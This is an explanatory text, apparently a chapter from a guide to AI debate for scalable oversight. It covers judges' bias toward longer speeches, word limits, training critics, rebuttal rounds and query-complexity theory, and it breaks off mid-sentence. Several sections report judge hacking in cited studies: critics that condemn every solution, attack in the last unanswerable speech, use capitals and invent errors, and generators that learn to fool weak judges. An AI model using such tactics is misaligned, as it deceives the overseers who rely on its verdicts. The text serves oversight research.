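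Suppose an experimenter has 200 such debates and doubles the length of one side in each. The padded side is correct in 100 and wrong in the other 100. Within each group, the padded side comes first in the prompt in half the debates and, if the debaters take turns, speaks last in half. A judge with no preference for length should give the padded side about 100 wins, however accurate the judge is. The results below are invented.

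| Side with padding | Debates | Its wins before padding | Its wins after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side | 100 | 88 | 94 |
| Wrong side | 100 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 118 |

The padded side won 118 of 200 debates, or 59%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 200) ≈ 6.8 points,

so the interval runs from 52% to 66%. It excludes 50%, which is evidence of a preference for length. On Soumik's scale the score is 0.59 − 0.41 = +0.18.

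Comparing each verdict with the verdict on the same debate before padding gives a more precise answer. Suppose that, out of 200 verdicts, 24 moved to the padded side and 6 moved away. The net shift is 18 verdicts, or 9 percentage points. The formula for changed verdicts used in the long-transcript test gives a margin of error of 5.2 points, so the true shift is probably between 4 and 14 points.

The experimenter should also run the unpadded debates a second time. If 8 of 200 verdicts change on repetition and 30 change after padding, the excess is 22, or 11 percentage points. If repetition also changed nearly 30, the judge would be too inconsistent for the padding result to mean much.

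Most of the problem doesn't show up in average accuracy, which fell only from 88% to 85%. Accuracy was 94% when the correct side was longer, but 76% when the wrong side was longer. If debaters with weak cases tend to write more, or learn to in training, 76% is a better guide than 85% to how the judge will perform.

Whether a shift of 4 to 14 points is a problem depends on the smallest effect that matters. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when the whole interval for the excess lies above 5 points. If the same standard is applied to the net shift, this result is unclear because the interval starts at 4. Using about 340 debates would reduce the margin to 4 points, which would settle the question if the shift stayed at 9. Asking the same judge for more verdicts on the same 200 debates would add little. Yang and colleagues found that errors were highly correlated across repeated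 samples from one judge. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B were right 48% of the time, compared with 46% for one.

To check that the judge responds to content, the experimenter takes a smaller set of 50 debates and replaces the correct side's decisive quotation, and the argument built on it, with filler of the same length. Because the length stays the same, any change in the verdict must come from the change in content. A good judge should become much less accurate on these transcripts. If accuracy barely falls, the judge wasn't relying on that evidence, and a neutral result on the padded debates is not reassuring.

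If the audit finds a bias, the organiser can limit speech length or adjust the verdicts statistically. The audit needs repeating whenever the judge model, its version or its prompt changes.

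## Setting and enforcing word limits

A word limit reduces how much a judge has to read and caps the advantage a debater can gain by writing more. Models often miss length targets, so the organiser also has to decide what happens to a speech that is too long. If the debaters are fixed models, a program can discard the speech and request another. If the debaters are still in training, the organiser can lower the reward for long speeches so they learn to stay within the limit.

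### Rejecting speeches of the wrong length

Clear instructions help debaters stay within a word limit. Carro and colleagues told their debaters not to exceed the limit and explained that a short paragraph has about 100 words. They also told them not to write concluding paragraphs, since more rounds would follow.

Khan and colleagues found that when they asked for a certain length, speeches clustered around the target but varied a good deal. They therefore aimed well below their limit of 150 words and filtered the results:

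1. The prompt asks for 100 words.
2. The debater writes more drafts than the experiment needs.
3. A program rejects every draft with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words.
4. If too few drafts remain, the program truncates long ones, keeping quotations intact.

If draft lengths are spread evenly around the target, asking for 150 words when the limit is 150 would put about half the drafts over it. Asking for 100 leaves room for drafts that run long.

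The number of spare drafts needed depends on how often the debater misses the range. Khan and colleagues' main debater needed 16 usable drafts of each speech. If a fifth of drafts fell outside the range, 20 drafts would yield 16 usable ones on average, but often fewer. With 24 drafts, the chance of getting at least 16 usable ones rises to about 96%.

The filter should come before the model chooses the best draft. GPT-4-Turbo chose the drafts in the final test, and as a judge it had rated debaters more highly when they wrote more. If it could choose from drafts of any length, it might pick long ones. The filter should also come after any revision, because revised speeches tended to be longer.

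Truncation is a last resort because it removes the end of a speech, however important that is. A quotation cut off halfway might lose the words that matter, and it might also go unverified because the checking program can't find its closing marker.

The filter still allows one side to write more than twice as much as the other. Over three rounds, a side that writes 150 words per speech produces 450 words, while a side that writes 70 produces 210. Differences this large were probably rare, since GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to 100 words, but other models varied more.

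### Giving each protocol the same number of words

The most text that a judge can receive from the debaters or the consultant is

total words = number of speakers × words per speech × rounds.

In Khan and colleagues' debates, two debaters each write up to 150 words per round for three rounds, so the judge reads up to 900 words. Their consultancies reach the same total by allowing the single consultant 300 words per round. With a limit of 150, the judge would read at most 450 words in a consultancy.

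Khan and colleagues did not match the total length of debate and consultancy transcripts in their first five human experiments. The first four had no enforced word limits, and the fifth compared short speeches with long ones. In the sixth, they gave consultants twice as many words as each debater to rule out the possibility that debate won because its transcripts were longer. Debate still beat consultancy in that experiment, which covered 16 questions and 318 verdicts.

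Sixteen questions are too few to be conclusive, but debate kept a ten-point lead in the much larger final test. That test used the same limits, so a larger word allowance can't explain the lead.

Matching the total word counts also lets a consultant develop one argument over 300 words, while a debater has to stop at 150. To check whether this matters, an organiser could add a consultancy with six speeches of 150 words. The total would still be 900 words, but the judge would have more chances to ask questions.

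These limits equalise only the maximum length. If consultants use less of their allowance than debaters do, as they did in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the transcripts will still differ in length. The organiser should report the average word count for each protocol as well as the limits.

### Training a critic under a word limit

Word limits matter most for debaters in training, which can learn to exploit a judge's preference for length. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, but the main evidence on word limits comes from results Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026.

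The researchers trained a single model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both the generator, which wrote the solutions, and the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that they froze so it couldn't learn to resist new tricks. Both Gemini models date from 2025. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them itself.

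The generator reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. The critic read it, reasoned in private and wrote a critique. The judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

The experiments tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critique. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to the number of words over it. The solution had no word limit. Neither did the private reasoning, so the critic could check a solution at length and then report its findings in a few sentences. The critic's usual prompt also told it to identify the single error that changed the answer and to stop after explaining that error.

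The limits were a response to the early runs in which critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that accuracy also collapsed in those runs. One likely reason is that the critic won whether the answer was right or wrong, so the generator got almost no extra reward for a correct solution.

### Results with the limits in place

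The table gives the generator's peak accuracy on problems that it had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a word-limited critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate peaked higher than the other judge-based method. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

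More importantly, accuracy levelled off after its peak when there was a critic, but declined without one as the generator learned to fool the judge. An organiser without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so using a critic is safer than using a method that has to be stopped at the right moment.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is

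MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. The invented figures below are for 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones.

| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
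|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 10 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the generator | 74 | 22 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Fooled by the critic | 10 | 1 | 34% | 0.13 |

When the generator fools the judge, accuracy falls by only eight points because most solutions are correct, but the MCC falls by more than half. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

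Part of that stability may be due to slower learning. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A generator that learns more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of the critic from that of slower learning.

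The paper compares the limits in an appendix, using one run each at 50, 100 and 150 words, plus a fourth run with a different critic prompt. All four had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy. They varied about as much as three runs without a critic that differed only in random seed. The 74.7% figure combines all four runs, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for each limit.

On these problems, tripling the limit from 50 to 150 words made no obvious difference. With only one run at each limit, a difference of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment also doesn't show at what length the critic starts to win unfairly, because the researchers tested nothing between 150 words and no limit.

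### What a short critique can leave out

Kenton and colleagues concede that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error fully, even when a longer explanation would have helped the judge.

In one of their sample transcripts, a short critique was enough. The generator had to minimize an expression and assumed that a certain quantity could reach a particular value. The critic pointed out in about 70 words that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive roots would have only one real root. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

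Competition problems suit short critiques because a single mistake often makes the answer wrong. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that the critic rarely needed more than 50. To explain an error in a large program, a critic may have to describe how two distant parts interact, so a limit that works for mathematics could be too tight.

Limits on the solution may do more harm than limits on the critique. In a separate experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the generator to write numbered steps, each under a character limit, and penalised violations. They hoped that short steps would be easier for the judge to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics. The experiment changed layout and length together, so their effects can't be separated.

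### Other ways to fool the judge

A critic that can't win by writing more may turn to tone and formatting. With a 150-word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, although the generator's accuracy remained stable. In their post, they describe critiques in which the critic insisted, in capital letters, that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

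With the usual judge, such tactics often failed. In another sample transcript, the critic raised a false objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. But when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often failed to catch them. Adding a rebuttal by the generator partly offset the damage.

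Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found more serious judge hacking in a similar setup. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version, the critic spoke twice and had the last word.

In that version, judge accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, a strategy the researchers call the spurious critique. It had also learned to agree with the solution in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the other side could no longer reply.

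Wells and colleagues capped each piece of generated text at 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words of ordinary prose. Their post describes no separate word limit or length penalty. The cap was nearly four times the loosest limit Kenton and colleagues set on critiques, but it was much stricter on private reasoning, for which they set no word limit.

The tighter word limit may not explain Kenton and colleagues' better result, because the judges, problems, training methods and order of speeches also differed. Wells and colleagues blame their critic's behaviour on the fact that it spoke last and gained nothing from being honest. They saw the same behaviour emerge more slowly with a stronger judge. A critic needs only a few words to call a correct solution incomplete, so a 100-word limit might not have prevented this.

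Accuracy on the problems rose during training even as the judge got worse. Wells and colleagues' explanation is that a good solution remained the proposer's best chance of winning, even if it would probably lose. Their results come from a single random seed, but they suggest that rising accuracy doesn't prove the judge is sound, so an organiser would need to check both.

Judge hacking can also happen without a critic or any increase in length. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to win a model judge's approval for their solutions to school mathematics problems. In one pairing where Wang compared lengths, the answers that fooled the judge were fluent solutions containing a mistake. They averaged 186 tokens, and the other answers averaged 183.

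A word limit therefore needs support from other rules. The organiser can remove bold type and change capitals to lower case before the judge reads a critique, and a program can check that quotations are real. Neither step will catch a calm, well-written false objection, so the organiser still has to measure the judge's accuracy on problems with known answers.

### A soft penalty and a hard cap

In training, an organiser can make the critic pay for each extra word or give a speech over the limit no reward at all. With a soft penalty, the critic's reward is

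share of the judge's votes − λ × words over the limit,

where λ is the price of one extra word. Kenton and colleagues don't report the size of their penalty, so the figures below are invented. They assume a limit of 100 words and a judge who votes eight times and is more easily persuaded by longer critiques.

| Words in critique | Votes won | Reward, no penalty | Reward, λ = 0.002 | Reward, λ = 0.003 | Reward, hard cap |
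|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 160 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 200 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 300 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0 |

At λ = 0.002, the critic does best with 200 words, twice the limit. Going from 100 to 200 words wins two more votes, which add 0.25 to the reward, while the penalty subtracts only 0.20. At λ = 0.003, the penalty is 0.30, so the critic does best by staying at 100 words. The penalty enforces the limit only if λ is greater than the reward an extra word can gain, which here is 0.0025. If the critic gets better at using extra words, it may start to exceed a limit it used to stay within, so the organiser should monitor actual lengths throughout training.

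A hard cap leaves no such loophole, but it treats a 110-word critique the same as a 300-word one. If every draft early in training runs over the limit, they all score zero, and the model can't learn from the scores that shorter drafts are better. A soft penalty rewards cutting even a few words. One option is to begin with a soft penalty and add the cap once most critiques are within the limit.

Neither rule fully protects the generator, because the judge has already read the long critique. In the 200-word case, the generator receives two of the eight votes, so its reward is 0.25 instead of 0.50, even if its solution was correct. To prevent this, the program can truncate the critique at the word limit before the judge reads it. The penalty is still useful because it teaches the critic to finish its point within the limit.

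A system that truncates texts shouldn't rely on the judge to notice that they are incomplete. In one of Wang's experiments, the judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that the program had cut off at 256 tokens. A weak judge may therefore not mark down unfinished work, though truncation didn't necessarily help these answers, because the judge came to accept nearly all wrong answers, complete or not.

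Word limits can be loose for mathematics and code, because a long equation without spaces counts as one word. Character or token limits are harder to get around in this way.

### Choosing a limit

The best limit depends on the task and the judge. An organiser can start with a low limit, raise it in steps, and stop when accuracy no longer improves or one side starts to dominate.

In a debate between two advocates, each speaking position should win about half the time if the correct answer is equally likely to be in either. In a debate with a critic, the critic's win rate should match the share of solutions that are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, a perfect judge would side with the critic a quarter of the time. The clearest sign of a dominant critic is that the judge rejects more and more correct solutions.

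Suppose an organiser has 400 solutions, 300 correct and 100 wrong. The critic writes a new critique of each one at every word limit. These figures are invented.

| Word limit | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Judge accuracy | Critic's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 30 | 82.5% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 30 | 86.3% | 26.3% |
| 200 | 80 | 36 | 86.0% | 29.0% |
| 400 | 90 | 120 | 67.5% | 52.5% |

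The organiser should set the limit at 100 words. Raising it from 50 to 100 helps the judge catch 15 more wrong solutions without rejecting any more correct ones. At 200 words, the judge catches another five wrong solutions but rejects six more correct ones, so the longer limit brings no benefit. At 400, the critic wins more than half the time even though only a quarter of the solutions are wrong.

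The gain between 50 and 100 words is 3.8 percentage points. If 25 verdicts became right and 10 became wrong, the formula for changed verdicts gives a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the gain is probably real. With only 100 solutions and the same proportions, the margin would be about 5.8 points, and the organiser couldn't tell the two limits apart. When two limits give similar results, the shorter one is better because it saves the judge's time, unless the longer one helps with an especially important kind of error.

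This test may be enough for fixed debaters, but debaters in training need a trial run at each limit, because a critic that behaves well with 200 words at first may learn to abuse them later. The organiser should track the length of critiques, the critic's share of wins and the judge's MCC on problems with known answers. If critiques grow to fill the limit and the judge rejects more correct solutions, the limit is too high.

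A short trial can give false reassurance. Wang measured how many training steps it took for a judge to accept half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The weakest judges reached that point after about 20 steps and the strongest after roughly 90 to 190. Step counts from one experiment don't carry over to another, so the trial should last as long as the planned training run, or the organiser should continue the same checks throughout the run.

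## Choosing the number of rounds and how much the judge reads

Each speech has a word limit, so the number of rounds determines how long the transcript can get. An extra round gives each side another chance to answer the other, but it also gives the judge more to read and gives a debater with a weak case another chance to mislead.

The protocol determines what each round adds to a debate. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides write at the same time, so they make their opening cases in round one, can't criticise each other until round two, and can't answer that criticism until round three. When a critic attacks a proposed answer instead, the criticism comes in the critic's first speech and the proposer replies next.

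### One to six rounds with older models

Khan and colleagues tested one to six rounds on 400 questions about science-fiction stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held steady. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. The researchers still used three rounds in their other experiments, because a debater needs that many to criticise and defend.

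If the usual limit of 150 words per speech applied, six rounds could produce 1,800 words, twice the normal maximum. Khan and colleagues don't describe a version that added rounds but kept the total length the same, so the weaker judge may have struggled with the extra text or with the extra arguments.

The researchers' explanation is that the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive as the debate went on. But when they used GPT-4-Turbo to score individual speeches, the wrong side's speeches became less convincing in later rounds. Both could be true if the wrong side's later speeches were more persuasive only to weaker judges. Debaters defending the correct answer also tended to repeat quotations, so later rounds often added little evidence.

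Consultancy improved with more rounds, but each new round also includes another question from the judge. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. This explanation gives no reason to expect the same benefit in a debate where the judge only reads.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested cutting both debate and consultancy from three turns to one. The tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics and logic, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The number of turns had no significant effect. Since a one-turn debate contains only opening speeches, the replies in the longer debates added nothing measurable. However, with 128 questions per task, a change of a few points on any one task could have gone unnoticed.

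Both studies used models from 2023 and early 2024 that had no training in debate. The 2024 team thought trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what their opponents had said.

### One critique without rebuttals

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a similar test with newer models. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem and the solution judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

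The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. For correct solutions,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN mean the same as in the formula for the MCC. A second F1 treats wrong solutions the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all, accuracy is 70%. But the two F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so macro-F1 is only 0.41.

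The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, with and without the rebuttal rounds.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, with rebuttals | Judge checked, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% | 100% |
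| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% | 25% |

Debate helped the first three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain halved to 7.3 points but remained significant. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

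Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Nearly all of the gain came from a single critique.

The evidence for this null result is stronger for code than for logic. If 6% of verdicts differed, the formula for changed verdicts gives a margin of error on the change in accuracy of about 1.5 points for the 976 programming problems and about 4 points for the 120 logic puzzles. Rebuttals could therefore have had a small effect on the logic puzzles.

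In the last two pairs, judges checked more often when they saw rebuttals but were no more accurate. The critic in these pairs was no better than the judge, so examining its claims more closely could do little to improve accuracy.

### When a rebuttal helped

In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a rebuttal in which the generator answered the critique. The rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the usual judge. They also tested it with the weakened judge, which should depend more on what the debaters wrote because it lacks reasoning.

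With the weakened judge, training with a rebuttal worked better than training with a critique alone, and training with neither worked worst. The rebuttal slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and the generator solved more problems. It was nearly as accurate as a generator trained with the usual judge and a critique but no rebuttal.

The rebuttals were flawed as arguments, since the generator learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. But when the judge saw the rebuttal, it focused more on mathematical details and was less easily swayed by the critic's invented errors.

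Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) provides further evidence for rebuttals. The researchers imitated the pressure of training by generating many candidates and selecting those that won. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was right. The researchers then measured how often the winning solution was correct.

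On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best without a critique raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the loss in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on proofs in the formal language Lean.

To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs. The main experiment had only 28 questions, but a second set of 30, chosen at random from those the proposer sometimes got right, showed the same general trends.

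### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how freely the opponent can make false objections, and whether the judge can dismiss them unaided.

| Study | Change | Opponent's position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | One to six rounds | Must defend the other answer | Weaker judge got worse, stronger one held steady |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | One turn or three | Must defend the other answer | No significant effect |
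| Elasky and colleagues | Critique with or without rebuttals | May agree with the solution | No measurable effect |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, usual judge | Rebuttal added | Earns more by attacking | No benefit in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, weakened judge | Rebuttal added | Earns more by attacking | More accurate solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Rebuttal added | Must attack | Better on two tasks, worse on one |

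In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic could agree with a good solution, and most of its mistakes were failures to object, so a rebuttal had few false objections to correct. The team agreed with a commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiment, that its form of debate was not adversarial.

Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, told its critic never to concede. To save money, it also ran the critic without private reasoning, so the critic often listed several flaws before finding that they were not flaws. Kenton and colleagues' critic also invented errors. Their usual judge could often tell that the errors were invented, but their weakened judge needed the generator to point this out.

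The experiments also measured different things. Elasky and colleagues counted individual verdicts, while the two studies that found a benefit measured the solutions that training or selection produced. Suppose a judge gives a wrong solution a 70% chance of being right and a correct one 65%. After reading rebuttals, it gives the wrong solution 68% and the correct one 72%. The judge would accept both solutions before and after the rebuttals, so no verdict changes, but the correct solution now ranks higher and is selected.

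Later rounds may also be useful when the judge hasn't read the source text, because debaters can keep quoting from it. Michael and colleagues' human debaters did this, while the model debaters in the older experiments often repeated themselves.

Some results remain unexplained. On the Lean proofs, rebuttals made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be correct, which suggests that they persuaded the judge to dismiss valid objections. It is unclear why this happened only on the Lean proofs. On the programming questions, Arcadia Alignment also let its judge reason before deciding, which changed little except when there was no critic. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggest that a judge that can reason does not need rebuttals. If so, letting the judge reason should have reduced the benefit of rebuttals.

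The false-objection account also predicts a benefit in the 2024 experiment, where one debater always had to defend a wrong answer and some judges were weak, but there was none. All three 2026 experiments used model judges, so they don't show whether a rebuttal helps a human judge.

### Testing an extra round

An organiser can start with an answer and one critique, then test whether adding a rebuttal improves verdicts on cases with known answers. The organiser should count rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong solutions separately, because a rebuttal can persuade the judge to dismiss a false objection to a correct solution or a true objection to a wrong one. These invented figures are for 300 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones.

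| Transcript | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution and critique | 45 | 20 | 83.8% |
| With a rebuttal | 18 | 26 | 89.0% |

Here the rebuttal corrects 27 verdicts and makes six correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 5.3 points, with a margin of error of 2.8 points if no other verdicts changed. Whether the rebuttal is worth adding depends on how the organiser will use the verdicts. In training, accepting a wrong solution rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. An organiser who considers the first error five times as bad as the second would make things slightly worse by adding this rebuttal, because the six new errors would count as 30, more than the 27 corrected.

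The gain could also come from letting the proposer write more. To check, the organiser can have the proposer write a defence as long as the rebuttal before seeing the critique. If that defence works as well as the rebuttal, replying to the critique isn't what helps. For a debate between two advocates, the equivalent test compares one round of 300-word speeches with three rounds of 100-word speeches. The judge reads 600 words either way, but the debaters can answer each other only in the three-round format.

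A 150-word rebuttal adds about 0.6 minutes of reading for a human judge. Over 10,000 verdicts, that comes to 105 hours, or $3,700 at $35 an hour. If the rebuttals corrected a net 200 verdicts, each correction would cost about $18.

### Checking one claim instead of the whole transcript

Another way to save the judge's time is to let the debate run long but have the judge read only a small part of it. In Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes, the judge checks only the last disputed number.

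*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little such a judge could read in principle. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must inspect to be sure of the right answer, given that the honest debater must be able to win whatever the other debater does. Bits the judge reads from the question's input and from the transcript both count. Unread bits don't count, however long the transcript is.

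The main technique is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a mistake. Suppose the calculation is a circuit of 1,024 logic gates, each taking two bits and producing one. Alice argues that the final output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate where her output doesn't follow from its inputs. Identifying one gate among 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
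3. The judge reads Bob's 10 bits, then looks up Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs.

Say Bob names gate 700, an AND gate, which should produce 1 when both inputs are 1. If Alice has written 1 and 1 for the inputs but 0 for the output, Bob wins. If her output is right, she wins. When the true answer is 1, Alice can't reach 0 without getting at least one gate wrong, so an honest Bob always has something to point to. (If she admits that the final output is 1, he can simply point to that.)

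The judge inspects 13 bits out of more than a thousand. In general, for a circuit with s gates,

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

Doubling the size of the calculation adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge needs at least log₂(n) queries. Each query reads one bit, which can send the search in one of two directions, so a judge who makes too few queries could never reach some parts of the input. Letting the judge choose bits at random and err up to a third of the time would save at most about three queries.

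Their main theorem covers every problem that debate can settle efficiently. This class, PSPACE/poly, extends PSPACE by allowing a limited amount of fixed advice for each input size. For all these problems, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the input size. The researchers give around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, leaving out a constant that depends on the problem. If checking the debate in full would take a circuit with n² gates, the formula gives about 43 queries, which is still a tiny fraction of the input.

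### What the theory assumes

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the mistake. It also assumes a judge who knows exactly how the calculation should work and never misreads a gate. Among their open questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debates between real language models would need so few queries. They also ask what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a black-box language model, or when a question depends on human values.

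Limited computing power is a serious problem because a dishonest debater may be able to write an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw the opponent can't find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule against arguments that would fail if a single step were wrong.

In their example, Alice claims that most of the correct papers in a field support some assumption, and she says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misrepresented. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds, and his chance of catching a false one is at least

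(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rule, she loses if he objects that her argument is too sensitive.

The human checks only one final claim in each run of the protocol, but one run may miss the lie. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of finding it in each run, it takes 11 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. If papers depend on other claims in the same way, and those on others, a three-level argument gives Bob only a 1/64 chance per run. It then takes 191 runs, or about 16 hours if the human spends five minutes on each. That is far less work than checking all 970,000 claims at the bottom of the tree, but much more than a single check.

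### Bits inspected and minutes of reading

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the human effort in a debate by the number of queries. Deciding how much a judge should read in practice requires a different measure. A 900-word transcript contains about 5,400 characters, or 43,000 bits at eight bits per character, and most adults can read it in about four minutes. The thirteen bits in the example wouldn't encode two letters at that rate, and they are enough only because the judge already knows what every gate does and how the gates connect.

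Human judges have to learn the equivalent for each case. Before checking one disputed claim, they need to understand the question, the terms and why the answer depends on that claim. The check itself may take seconds if the question is whether a quotation appears in a story, or an hour if it is whether a statistical assumption is reasonable. A more realistic estimate is

judging time = time to understand the dispute + number of checks × time per check.

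Only the number of checks resembles the quantity in the theorem.

Having the judge read only part of a short debate saves little time. If a verdict takes 9.3 minutes and the judge reads 150 words instead of 900, the saving is about 3.2 minutes, or a third, assuming the rest of the work stays the same. A 20,000-word transcript would take 84 minutes just to read, so narrowing the dispute could save more than an hour.

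Narrowing also makes the verdict depend more on each judgement. If the verdict rests on one claim and the judge gets such claims wrong 10% of the time, 10% of verdicts will be wrong, because no other exchange can correct the error. Anthropic (2023) described a design that avoids this by having the judge evaluate the whole argument. The company expected this design to be less brittle but to make some questions "extremely expensive to resolve."

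### Quotation panels, retrieval and summaries

An organiser can also make an ordinary transcript easier for judges to navigate. The safest aids mark or rearrange the text without removing anything. Two research teams provided displays of this kind but did not test them. Khan and colleagues' interface highlighted verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Michael and colleagues' panel listed quotations in story order, which can show that a promise quoted by one side came before a betrayal quoted by the other.

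Some model judges may do better reading only the panel of quotations instead of the speeches, since Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate when it was given only quotations. But the panel can only include what the debaters chose to quote, and their choices often decided the verdict. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that would have proved them wrong. An opponent can quote the missing passages, but debaters on the correct side often failed to choose their quotations well.

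The same risk arises whenever someone shortens a transcript. Suppose a debate contains twelve quotations, one of which is decisive, and the judge will see only three. The judge is right 95% of the time with the decisive quotation and 55% without it. Choosing three at random gives an accuracy of

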